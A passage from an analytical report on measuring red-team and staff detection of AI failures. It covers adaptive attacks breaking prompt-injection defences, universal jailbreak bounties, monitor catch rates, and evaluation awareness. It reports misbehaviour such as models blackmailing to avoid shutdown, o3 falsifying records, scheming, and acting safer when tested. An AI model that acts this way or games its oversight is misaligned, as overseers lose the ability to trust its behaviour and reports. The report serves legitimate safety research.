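The third estimate, the rule of three, applies when a series of trials produces no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of getting through $n$ independent trials without one is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives approximately

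$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 trials with no failures, the failure rate could still be about 0.3%. Any higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing that result.

If staff run 200,000 sessions with an agent over several months, about 600 could fail at that rate. The real number may well be zero, but 1,000 clean trials aren't enough to establish that. The company would need 600,000 clean trials to lower the limit to one failure in 200,000 sessions.

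A thousand red-team attacks may fail without revealing a fault that appears when an engineer leaves an ordinary job running overnight. The company therefore also needs to test the agent on a random sample of tasks like those its staff give it, and needs a reliable way to notice when one goes wrong.

None of the three estimates can account for kinds of flaws that no tester can reach. They are most useful for keeping a company from treating a low count as reassuring when its own records give it reason for doubt.

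### Bringing in new testers

If testers run out of ideas, the obvious remedy is to replace some of them. The best evidence for this comes from bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws in their software. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart et al., 2016) examined 35 programmes on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for many companies. Over time, the number of flaws found in a programme fell, and so did the returns to each researcher who stayed with it. Maillart and colleagues advise companies to keep recruiting new researchers.

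Reports also fall because some researchers leave for newly launched programmes, where the easy flaws haven't been found yet. A drop in reports can therefore mean that fewer people are looking. A company that runs a bounty or an internal contest should record how many people took part and for how long, or it won't be able to interpret the number of reports.

These findings are about conventional software, and bounty hunters can choose where to spend their time, which employees usually can't. A similar pattern is still reasonable to expect with AI, because people testing it also develop favourite attacks. The reporters who took over Anthropic's shop found plenty to exploit, but a fairer test would give a new team and the old team the same version, access and hours. If the new team found many flaws that the old team had missed, the company would know that its count had fallen at least partly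 because of weaknesses in its testing.

The backgrounds of new testers probably matter more than how often a company rotates them. Replacing five security engineers with five others with similar backgrounds may not add many ideas. Ahmad and colleagues report that OpenAI selects its outside testers for each system. For GPT-4, it gave priority to fields such as the natural sciences and cybersecurity, while for the image generator DALL-E 3, it needed people who understood misinformation and bias in pictures.

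Ahmad and colleagues also suggest that an internal team can tell outside testers where to look. This saves the outside testers time, but it may direct them to places the internal team has already searched. A company could have them test without guidance for the first few days and then show them the earlier findings. They would rediscover some known flaws, and if the company left those flaws unrepaired in the test copy, it could use the overlap for a capture-recapture estimate. The company would also have to keep some experienced testers, since newcomers don't know the tools or the system's history.

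### What outside bounties add

A bounty can bring in more new testers than rotation because it can reach far more people than any company employs. According to *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (2021), Netscape started the practice in 1995 and large technology companies including Google and Microsoft now run programmes, but the benefits remain hard to quantify.

Successful testers can be rare, as Anthropic found when it looked for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets past a model's safeguards on most questions in a dangerous subject. In one exercise, 405 invited testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more and found none that drew out as much detail as an unguarded model would give. In a later public challenge, 339 people got past the safeguards on the first of eight questions, but only four did so on all eight. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more,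 and the average was 50.

The two exercises used different versions of the safeguards, so they don't show that the public is better than invited testers at getting past them. But only about one in 85 of the people who passed the first question passed all eight, and a standing team of ten might well include nobody who could. Time also matters, because if Anthropic had given each person only one working day, it would have recorded no complete success and the safeguards would have looked stronger than they were.

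In May 2025 Anthropic was paying between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak that could extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For 50 hours of work, the top payment comes to $520 an hour. The company planned to track how many people were active in the programme and to consider higher payments or more recruitment if there were too few. It also planned to look for signs that jailbreaks were worth more elsewhere, since people who can sell a flaw for more may not report it.

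Bounties are harder to use for internal deployment. The system that most needs testing may have access to private code and unreleased models, which a company will not open to outsiders. The company can instead offer a copy with invented data, or a released product that uses the same safeguards. Either would test only part of the internal system and leave out the permissions that make it risky.

### Attacks that adapt to the defence

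New testers won't help much if the company gives them last year's list of attacks. An adaptive attack is one that the tester designs or adjusts for the particular defence being tested. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured how much difference adapting the attack makes. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences. Some were meant to stop users from obtaining harmful answers, and others to stop instructions hidden in a document or message from taking control of an agent.

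Most of the 12 defences originally had reported attack success rates near zero, but the researchers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. One model trained to resist hidden instructions failed against 2% of attacks in a fixed test suite and 96% of adaptive attacks. For two defences that added protective wording to the model's instructions, attack success rates rose from as low as 1% to more than 95%. The most resistant of four filters let through 71% of attacks.

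The original tests had mostly relied on known attacks, or on general-purpose methods that nobody had adjusted to the defence. Some developers had also used examples of known attacks to build their defences. Nasr and colleagues warn that this makes it easy to fit a defence too closely to a small set of examples, and that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public tests are often among the easiest to break. The study didn't follow any system over time, but it shows that a low score on familiar attacks may be a poor guide to how a system handles new ones. A company that has spent a year fixing the flaws its usual attacks expose could likewise see low scores while its system remains vulnerable to new attacks.

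Knowing how a defence works gives testers an advantage. Against one defence, the automated attack succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% with it. The researchers therefore advise AI companies to give human red teamers the details of every defence in the system. An internal team can get these details more easily than almost anyone else. The researchers also advise people who build a defence to spend some time trying to break it, since its builders are often best placed to find its weaknesses.

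People did better than software in this study. It included a contest with more than 500 participants, who together succeeded in every case on a selected set of defences and tasks, while an automated search succeeded in 69%. The comparison is between a large crowd and one program, and the gap may be smaller now because AI models that act as attackers have improved since 2025.

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether the defences could be beaten, not how much it would cost. The 12 rates come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences. A filter that fails against a determined expert may still stop a careless employee or an unskilled attacker, and the researchers consider such filters useful as part of a larger defence.

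Work published in 2026 has mostly accepted the argument and tried to apply it. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) requires every attacker in its tests to know the defence, and identifies the one defence for which limited resources prevented this. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a similar procedure for defences that check an agent's actions. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that results depend heavily on the attacker's budget, because an attacker needs only one method that works. It recommends specifying the attacks in advance and checking that the system is still useful, to distinguish a general improvement from the suppression of particular attacks.

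At least one defence has done better. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) reports that a new design stopped 94% of attacks in a fixed test suite and did only modestly worse against adaptive ones. No attacker authorised an action, and the paper offers a proof that the design makes this impossible. But the designers were testing their own defence, in 30 scenarios with a small budget for each. By the rule of three, even 30 trials without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10%, so most of the confidence that attackers can't authorise actions has to come from the proof.

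An adaptive attack takes skilled people, time and often a lot of computing, and the company has to repeat it when the defence changes. It makes sense to reserve this effort for the safeguards whose failure would do the most harm. The company should also record the staff hours and computing used each time, because a lower attack success rate after a cut in hours is not evidence of a stronger defence.

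### Choosing new goals

Testers can also change what they are trying to make the system do. A team that has spent months getting an assistant to produce forbidden text may find few new flaws of that kind, but it may never have tried to make the assistant approve a payment. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teams should look for failures throughout a system's life, from the decision to build it to its retirement. They also note that most AI experts neglect risks from insiders and that most testing is in English. These two gaps are good places to start in a company whose staff have wide access and work in several languages. Majumdar and colleagues do not measure how many extra flaws this broader testing would find.

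Old areas are still worth some testing because defects tend to cluster. According to the same certificate notes that describe the pesticide paradox, a small number of modules usually contain most of the defects. If an agent has mishandled file permissions three times, a fourth problem with permissions is fairly likely. A red team could split each round between areas where it has found flaws before and a goal it has never tried, then adjust the split based on the results.

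New goals make the monthly count harder to interpret. A jump in findings after a change of goal doesn't mean the system has become worse, because the flaws may have been there all along. The team should therefore record findings separately for each goal. If the count for an old goal has been falling for months and testing for a new goal finds ten flaws in a week, the old trend was a poor guide to how many flaws the whole system had.

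### Keeping regression tests separate

A company needs regression tests as well as searches for new flaws. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI turns some of its testers' findings into automated tests, which can then check whether a model still refuses a set of requests as it changes. A company needs to count the results of regression tests like these separately, because finding nothing is the desired result of a regression test but may mean that a search for new flaws has failed.

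Combining regression tests and new attempts in one failure rate can make the rate of new discoveries appear to fall when it hasn't. Suppose a team runs 300 regression tests, all of which pass, and makes 100 new attempts, which reveal ten flaws. Its combined failure rate is 2.5%. A year later, it runs 900 regression tests, all of which pass, and makes 100 new attempts, which again reveal ten flaws. The combined rate has fallen to 1%, although the team is finding new flaws at the same rate as before.

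A growing collection of old tests can also take time away from the search for new flaws. The old tests are easy to run, and a long list of passes looks good in a review, while a week spent on an idea that may lead nowhere is harder to justify. Teams can protect the search by setting aside fixed hours for it. Developers who train a model on the regression tests should also keep some variations out of training, since otherwise the model may pass only because it has learned the wording.

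## Why staff stop looking for failures

Testers who still have plenty of ideas can miss a flaw because they no longer expect to find one. Staff who use a model every day can also gradually pay less attention to what it does as they see it work. Researchers have studied this kind of inattention since the 1940s, mostly among people who watch screens, search images or supervise machines. It has several causes, and a remedy for one may not work for another.

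No published study seems to have tracked an AI red team's detection rate over months. The view that familiarity makes AI testers worse is therefore inferred from other kinds of work, and its strength depends on how closely that work resembles AI testing.

### Attention during a long watch

During the Second World War, the British air force wanted to know why radar operators hunting submarines missed signals late in a watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a simpler version of the job, described in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). Volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in small, regular steps. Occasionally, at irregular intervals, it jumped twice the usual distance, and they had to press a key. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that.

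Volunteers who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest stayed close to their starting level of performance. Telling people about their hits and misses also helped.

This kind of decline probably affects anyone who reads agents' logs for hours at a stretch. It can't explain why a team finds less in October than it did in April, because people recover with sleep. It also has little to do with attacking a model, which is varied work with a result every few seconds. The remedy is easy but applies only to log review, which people should do in short sessions.

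### Failures that hardly ever occur

The rarity of failures is a more serious problem in a long deployment. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered images somewhat like X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The tools were no harder to see, but people who rarely found one gave up each search sooner.

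Anthropic has described something similar among its own staff. Claude Code, its programming agent, usually asks the user before it runs a command that isn't on the user's approved list. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, says this check seems weak against even simple disguises. The company thinks the likely reason is that users take little care because the vast majority of these reviews turn up nothing malicious. This is the company's judgement, not a measurement, but Wolfe's experiment would suggest the same explanation.

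The effect may well be stronger with AI than in the laboratory. Wolfe's volunteers knew what a tool looked like and saw one in 1% of images even in the hardest condition. An engineer approving commands may never have seen a malicious one and may not know what it would look like. But an engineer usually understands the task, so an unrelated command can stand out in a way that a blurred hammer doesn't.

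Red teamers are partly protected because they create their own targets. A team that succeeds in one attack out of ten isn't looking for something rare. But as developers repair flaws, successes become less common and the team's work begins to resemble the 1% condition, which may make the testers less thorough.

Wolfe's group later tried several ways to reduce the misses, and most failed. One that worked was giving people short bursts of practice with common targets and immediate feedback. They then did better for a while on images that rarely contained targets. A red team could do the same before each round by spending an hour on a copy of the system with several known flaws.

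### Relying on a system that usually works

People also check a machine less when it has been reliable and they have other things to do. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on this in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). In one of the main experiments, which Parasuraman ran with two colleagues in the early 1990s, volunteers used a simple flight simulator. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to step in if it missed a fault. They caught about a third of the faults the system missed when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. People whose only task was to watch the gauges caught nearly all of them.

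So the volunteers could see the faults, but they had moved their attention to the jobs that seemed to need it. That is often sensible, which makes it hard to train away. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that experts are as prone to it as beginners and that simple practice doesn't cure it. They also conclude that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it, and that this bias affects teams as well as individuals.

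Of the laboratory findings, this one applies most directly to everyday staff use. An engineer who runs an agent while answering messages is in much the same position as the volunteers in the simulator. Anthropic reports that most Claude Code users let the tool apply code changes and run simple commands without asking them first. This saves them a lot of time, and the agent is nearly always right, but their approval then provides no protection.

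The finding applies less well to a dedicated red team, whose only job is to look for failures. It may apply again if the team relies on an automated tool to grade its attacks and stops reading the transcripts. In related experiments, people monitored a system better after briefly doing its job themselves. A company could use this result by having graders grade a batch of attacks by hand every week before they see the tool's grades.

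### Getting used to small departures

Sometimes people notice, report and discuss a problem, then decide that it is normal. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes this pattern in the history of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

The designers of the space shuttle's booster rockets expected that hot gas would never damage the rubber rings sealing the joints. Engineers found damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They studied it and concluded that the joint had enough safety margin, and the shuttle flew again. NASA recovered the boosters from 23 flights before the Challenger accident, and seven of those flights had damage at the type of joint that eventually failed. Each safe landing made the damage look more acceptable, until the engineers treated it as routine even though the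 design allowed for none. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. Production pressure contributed, but she found that the people involved had mostly followed NASA's rules, so telling them to obey the rules would not have helped.

Her book describes a mechanism that AI testers can watch for, but as a history of a single disaster, it can't show how often that mechanism operates. Many organisations tolerate small departures for years without harm, and few books are written about them.

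According to Anthropic, Opus 4.6 very rarely takes actions that bear on security, such as trying to overwrite the main version of a shared codebase or using login credentials in a way the user didn't intend, but it does so slightly more often than Opus 4.5 did. Staff are less likely to investigate failures that are rare and have no clear path to catastrophe. This is a reasonable way to spend limited time, but it is also how a company could get used to such actions. If every new version did something 20% more often than the last, no single increase would alarm anyone, but after ten versions it would be happening about six times as often.

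The obvious defence is to compare each result with a limit the company wrote down before deployment, as well as with the previous model. Anthropic does some of this by listing in advance findings that would undermine its argument that Opus 4.6 is safe, such as the discovery that a similarly capable model can plant a lasting weakness in the company's code without anyone noticing. Such limits work only if somebody refuses to move them when a model reaches them.

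### What phishing drills suggest about training

Managers who worry about inattentive staff usually train them. The best evidence on whether that works comes from phishing, in which an attacker's email tricks someone into clicking a link or giving away a password. Companies train staff to spot such emails and then test them with fake ones. Everyday AI use is fairly similar, since in both cases people are busy with other work and must notice something rare and harmful among many harmless things.

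*An Investigation of Phishing Awareness and Education over Time* (Reinheimer et al., 2020) followed a training programme at a German public authority with 409 employees. Staff were better at telling phishing emails from genuine ones immediately after the training and four months later than they had been before it. By six months, the improvement was no longer statistically significant. The researchers then tested four kinds of reminder. Those with videos or interactive examples worked best, and their effects lasted at least another six months.

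That study tested whether people could recognise a phishing email when asked to. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho et al., 2025) looked at what people did at work. Over eight months, the researchers sent ten fake phishing emails to about 19,500 employees of a large American healthcare organisation, and randomly assigned different kinds of training to those who fell for one. The trained groups' average failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the untrained group's. Recently completing the annual security course made no significant difference. Most people spent very little time on the training page.

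The content of the email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients fell for the least convincing email, while about 30% fell for the most convincing. By the end, more than half of the staff had fallen for at least one.

The two results are compatible, because people can know what to look for and still not look. For an AI company, the German study is the better guide to how often to repeat a course, and the American one is the better guide to how much the course will help. We can't learn much from either about specialists, whose job is to be suspicious. Noticing that an agent has skipped a test without reporting it takes more expertise than noticing a strange email address, so a general course might achieve even less. It is more promising to rely less on people's attention, for example by having the software block dangerous commands instead of asking a busy person to approve them.

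### Everyday staff use as evidence

These findings matter beyond training because AI companies use their own staff's experience as evidence that a model is safe. In a pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) wrote that it expected ordinary use by staff, especially early in a deployment, to be one of the main ways it would detect attempted sabotage. Employees report odd behaviour by clicking a thumbs-down button or posting in an internal channel. During their first few days with a new model, they use it more cautiously and are especially inclined to report problems.

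The corresponding passage on Opus 4.6, from about six months later, repeats the observation about the first days but omits the statement that staff use is one of the main ways of detecting sabotage. Because a new model usually takes several days or weeks to become the default tool, according to Anthropic, people are most cautious when they are using it least.

Suppose an agent does something harmful once in every 10,000 sessions. If staff run 2,000 sessions in the first week, while they are alert, there is about an 18% chance that it happens at least once. If they later run 50,000 sessions a week, it will happen about five times a week, but by then they will have stopped expecting it.

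A period with no reported problems, like a round of red teaming that finds none, is weak evidence that none exist if staff would probably have missed them. Anthropic has not published a figure for how often its staff would notice and report a problem. It says it has not evaluated how well its investigations of odd behaviour would catch a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend), and that those investigations might miss subtler cases.

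Outside reviewers also use uneventful deployment as evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR (2026) added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable up to a point, because the public is far larger than Anthropic's staff and includes people eager to report a failure. But few members of the public give the model the access it has inside Anthropic, so they would not see failures that depend on that access.

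Staff reports can also serve as a check on automated monitoring. OpenAI said in March 2026 that its automated review had caught every case that staff had reported, as well as others. This is good evidence that the review is more sensitive than the staff, but much weaker evidence that it catches everything. If staff report ten cases and the review finds 50, including all ten, the capture-recapture formula estimates a total of 50, which implies that the review missed nothing. But the formula assumes that the two methods work independently, and staff who have stopped looking closely will mostly report blatant cases that any reviewer would catch. The estimate can therefore leave out failures that are too subtle for either method to detect.

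In 2025, Anthropic's automated monitors caught only some of the known cases in which Claude clearly did something the user hadn't intended, though all of these cases were harmless. Staff were evidently still noticing things the monitors missed. Monitors have improved since then, and in August 2026 Anthropic said it had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of agents. Even so, a company that stops encouraging staff reports because its monitors seem to do better would lose its only regular check on those monitors.

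### A survey of 16 people

A company can also survey its staff, as Anthropic did to judge whether Opus 4.6 could automate AI research, which might speed up progress dangerously (*Risk Report*, 2026). The company asked 16 technical employees whether the model could probably replace an entry-level researcher within three months if given better tools. Anthropic reported that none of them thought so.

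Opus 4.6 scored 0.613 on one automated test of research ability, just above the 0.6 limit Anthropic had set for ruling out the ability of an entry-level researcher. The model had also completed nearly everything in another set of tests, so those tests could no longer provide much evidence. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's conclusion therefore rested mainly on the survey.

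METR obtained the survey questions and found several problems. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each thought there was a 40% chance would all have chosen it, and the result would have looked unanimously reassuring. Staff read in the title and opening lines that the survey would help decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and a heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thinks this wording could have nudged people towards lower estimates.

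The follow-up was also one-sided. Five of the 16 had at first given a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted those five and said they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not ask the other 11 whether they had been too relaxed. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, though it received only summaries of the exchanges. One of the five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic still counted that person among those who thought the model fell short. METR more accurately reported that, after the follow-up, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer.

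METR also doubts that people can judge what AI does for their own work. In a trial it published in July 2025, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster when they had in fact taken 19% longer. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people's ability to judge their own speed probably hasn't. Estimates in the Anthropic survey of how much Opus 4.6 raised productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, which hints at the same problem. Differences between jobs must explain some of that range, but it is hard to believe they explain all of it.

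METR still accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a whole field of research. It said that Anthropic's evidence alone would probably not have persuaded it. The lack of reports is better evidence here than it is for sabotage, because a company whose AI had automated a field of research would be hard to overlook, while successful sabotage goes unnoticed.

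For future surveys, METR recommends a larger sample, neutral wording, and either an answer option such as "below 1%" or a free choice of percentage. It also wants the company to report how long each person had used the model and with what access. Length of use matters for complacency too, because the company could then see whether people's answers change as they get used to a model.

### Planting flaws to measure the testers

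Opinions about how alert people are will always be weak evidence. A company can measure it by planting flaws on purpose and counting how many the testers find. Suppose someone outside the red team plants 20 flaws in a copy of a system, and the team finds 12. Its detection rate is 60%. If the team also finds nine real flaws during the same round, and real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, then the nine are about 60% of the total:

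$$\frac{9}{0.6} = 15$$

About six real flaws would remain.

The 60% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 20 planted flaws. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%, so the real total could be anywhere from about 12 to 23. Accounting for chance in finding the nine would widen that range.

The assumption that planted flaws are as hard to find as real ones can distort the estimate more than the small sample does. People tend to plant what they can think of, and testers in the same company tend to think of the same things. If the team finds 60% of the planted flaws but only 30% of the real ones, and it has found nine real flaws, it will estimate that there are 15 when there are 30. The best flaws to plant are real ones from earlier versions that the company has repaired, especially those found by accident after the red team had missed them. Testers who remember the old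 flaws would have to sit out the round, or the company could change the details.

Twenty planted flaws are also too few to show a modest decline. The table assumes that the team started at 60% and that the company plants the same number of flaws in an early and a later round. It uses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

| Later detection rate | Chance that 20 planted flaws per round reveal the decline | Planted flaws per round needed for an 80% chance |
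|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 10% | About 390 |
| 45% | About 15% | About 170 |
| 30% | About 50% | About 40 |

Even if the team's detection rate halved, the company would have only an even chance of noticing. A company that planted 20 flaws every month could improve its chances by pooling rounds and comparing the 120 flaws from the first half of the year with the 120 from the second. It would then have nearly a two-in-three chance of noticing a fall in the detection rate from 60% to 45%. A company that can't plant that many should use the exercise to learn which kinds of flaw its testers miss, and should not draw strong conclusions from a change between rounds.

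It is easier to test a reviewer on many cases when the reviewer is a machine. Anthropic tested the AI supervisor that checks Claude Code's actions on 187 invented cases of subtle misbehaviour, and it caught 91% of them. On two sets of planted cases from outside researchers, it caught all 37 in one and 98% of the 46 in the other. It also caught all five real sessions that staff had edited to include something harmful, but with only five sessions, that result is consistent with a true catch rate as low as 55%.

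The newer monitor's catch rates are much higher than those of an earlier monitor, which in 2025 caught 50% of the subtle cases and 70% of one of the outside sets. The two are hard to compare, because the 2025 figures came with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% and the 2026 figures don't include one. The 2026 supervisor flagged about 10,000 items a week. A monitor that flags more will catch more, but someone or something then has to sort through the flagged items.

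At Anthropic, a second model filtered out common false alarms and summarised what was left. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week. The planted cases tested only the supervisor, which caught 91% of them. If the filter kept 90% of the real problems it received and the researcher recognised 70% of those, the whole chain would catch only about 57%. These two rates are invented, but the researcher is looking for something that almost never appears, and Wolfe's volunteers missed the most targets when targets were rare. It would be worth sending planted cases through the filter and on to the researcher too.

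### Blind exercises in ordinary work

Airports already do something like this with their baggage screeners. In threat image projection, software adds a picture of a gun or another forbidden item to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener doesn't know which X-rays have been altered. Afterwards, the software reveals that the item was artificial and records whether the screener caught it, which gives the airport a detection rate for each screener. The method also makes targets more common and gives prompt feedback, both of which helped in the laboratory. But screeners may come to recognise the pictures, so the airport has to keep adding new ones.

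An AI company could plant harmless failures in its employees' ordinary sessions in the same way. An agent might claim to have run a test that it skipped, or ask for access to a folder that the task doesn't need. Because each employee needs to see only one failure, the company can include many more people than in a red-team round. With 170 people in their first week with a model and another 170 in their sixth month, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in reporting from 60% to 45%. Such a fall would be direct evidence of decay, which nobody has yet published.

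In the phishing results, some fake emails fooled over ten times as many people as others. If a company plants an easy failure in the first week and a hard one in the sixth month, it would therefore measure the difference between the failures rather than a change in how carefully staff look. It should use the same mix of easy and hard failures each time and assign them at random.

Exercises with planted failures can also backfire, because staff who know that some failures are fake may mistake a real one for a drill and ignore it. The company should tell everyone that exercises take place, ask them to report anything odd without guessing whether it is real, and reveal that a failure was planted only after they have reported it or the session has ended. Somebody must also keep a list of everything planted and remove it all, so that no deliberate weakness is left in a working system.

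### Looking for a planted objective

In the most ambitious published exercise of this kind, researchers planted an aim in a model instead of a bug in its software. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained a model to please the automated scorers that developers use in training, including in ways that made its answers worse, such as adding chocolate to recipes that didn't need it. They then asked four teams who didn't know about this aim to work out what was wrong with the model.

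Three teams had access to the model's internals and training data, and all three found the hidden aim. The fourth could only talk to the model, as a customer would, and did not find it. This suggests that access matters a great deal, which is encouraging for internal red teams because they can usually get it. But only one team had restricted access, so the difference could also be due to who was on the teams or to luck. Three successes out of four are consistent with a detection rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

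The teams also knew that there was something to find, which gave them a great advantage over staff six months into an uneventful deployment, or a red team that half expects to find nothing. The result therefore shows what motivated people can do in a short exercise, and probably overstates what they would notice in their daily work. A fairer test would sometimes give a team a model with nothing planted in it, so that teams could not be sure there was anything to find.

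Exercises like this take a lot of work to repeat. Anthropic says it needed heavy-handed training to give the model a consistent hidden aim, and then much more training to stop it from readily revealing that aim when asked. The company finds this somewhat reassuring because it suggests that a small accident in training is unlikely to produce such a model. But an aim that researchers trained into a model may leave different traces from one that developed by itself, so a team that is good at finding the first kind may not be good at finding the second.

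## When the model recognises that it is being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If this recognition changes the model's behaviour, even alert testers with fresh ideas may learn only how it behaves in tests.

A model may say that a scenario looks staged and still act as it would have otherwise. It can also be wrong, as Mythos 5 was when it mistook a real organisation's systems for a simulation. For a company whose staff give agents real permissions, that mistake may be the greater danger.

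### How a model spots a test

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, lists the clues to a test that more capable models pick up: synthetic data, inconsistent responses from tools, and obstacles that seem designed to test a particular behaviour. A test folder, for example, may contain a dozen tidy documents, including one that describes a way to cheat, while an engineer's working folder usually contains years of abandoned drafts and badly named files.

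Such obstacles often come from how researchers build a scenario. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, models threatened to expose a fictional user's affair to stop him from shutting them down. Aengus Lynch, its lead author, explains in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* that if a model decided to email the chief executive, the researchers added a line saying he was on a plane and out of reach. They kept closing off options this way. Each addition makes sense in a study of blackmail, but in a real office some honest option is almost always available.

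Models may also have seen tests of a similar style in training. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examines a stage of its o3 model's training meant to improve the model's abilities. Over that stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model said it was in one rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no such tests. The company suggests that metagaming, its term for reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario's story, is broadly useful for earning rewards.

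It isn't always obvious which clue leads a model to recognise a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that, in several openly available models, awareness depended on whether the task was plausible, not on how realistic the surrounding details were. A tester who spends a week inventing convincing names and dates may therefore leave the model just as aware of the test if the task itself is still implausible.

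### Why an unchanged test loses value

An environment that looked real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの安全性測定方法を解説* describes a chart from OpenAI's December post in which newer and larger models showed more awareness on every test. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that in a few months Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models.

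A simple calculation shows what this does to a fixed test suite. Let $a$ be the share of runs in which the model recognises the test, $f_1$ its failure rate in those runs, and $f_0$ its failure rate when it takes the scenario to be real. The test then reports a failure rate of

$$a f_1 + (1-a) f_0$$

Suppose the model fails 10% of the time when it thinks the scenario is real and 1% of the time when it recognises a test. If it recognises 10% of the runs as tests, the measured failure rate is 9.1%. If a later version recognises 80% of them, the measured rate is 2.8%. That is a drop of more than two-thirds, but the model still fails 10% of the time when it thinks the scenario is real. If the model instead failed more often when it recognised a test, the same rise in recognition would make an otherwise unchanged model look more dangerous.

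A company that knew $a$ and $f_1$ could work out $f_0$ from the test result. Unfortunately, $a$ is hard to measure.

### Measuring awareness

The simplest way to measure how often a model recognises a test is to read the reasoning it writes before it answers and count how often it mentions one. Under the grading rules printed in *Value Leakage* (2026), hedged remarks such as "this might be a test" count, as do comments about being in a simulated environment. Stricter rules would give a lower count for the same transcripts.

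Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so *EvalDetectBench* (2026) treats how often they mention testing as a lower bound on how often they recognise it. It notes that models which don't reason in writing mention testing less than 1% of the time, but their behaviour doesn't clearly suggest that they are unaware of it. Even written reasoning can be hard to interpret. During training, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever might be grading it, and researchers had to read many transcripts by hand to notice this.

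An OpenAI result shows how much this uncertainty matters. In a test of whether o3 would falsify records, metagaming appeared in 54.9% of runs late in its abilities training but only 2.7% in the released model. Misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI says the model may have learned either to behave well for good reasons or not to write down its thoughts about grading. In March 2026 it was still working on a way to distinguish between the two.

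Researchers can instead show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. *EvalDetectBench* describes an earlier benchmark that did this with 1,000 transcripts and nine leading models. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work. A score of 0.95 means the model would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one 95% of the time, and guessing would score 0.5. This method measures how well a model can identify tests when asked, but it can't show how often a model would consider unprompted whether it was being tested.

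In the third method, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell tests from real use by the model's internal activity. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes scored above 0.7 in all six models at the most informative layer, so every model's internal activity differed between the two kinds of prompt. But a probe may be detecting a difference in writing style that has no effect on what the model does.

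Researchers can test whether the difference matters by altering the internal activity and watching the behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently whenever it recognised a test. When they adjusted its internal activity, it behaved in tests as it did with real users. But as with planted objectives, a model that developed the behaviour on its own might respond differently.

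The same paper cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that when reasoning models write that they are being tested, this has little effect on their behaviour. A high rate of awareness is therefore a reason to check a result, but it doesn't prove the result wrong.

### When awareness makes a model look safer

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published the best-known evidence that awareness of being tested can make a model look better behaved than it is. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* describes tests for scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. Several leading models behaved in ways consistent with scheming, and the researchers developed a form of training to reduce this behaviour.

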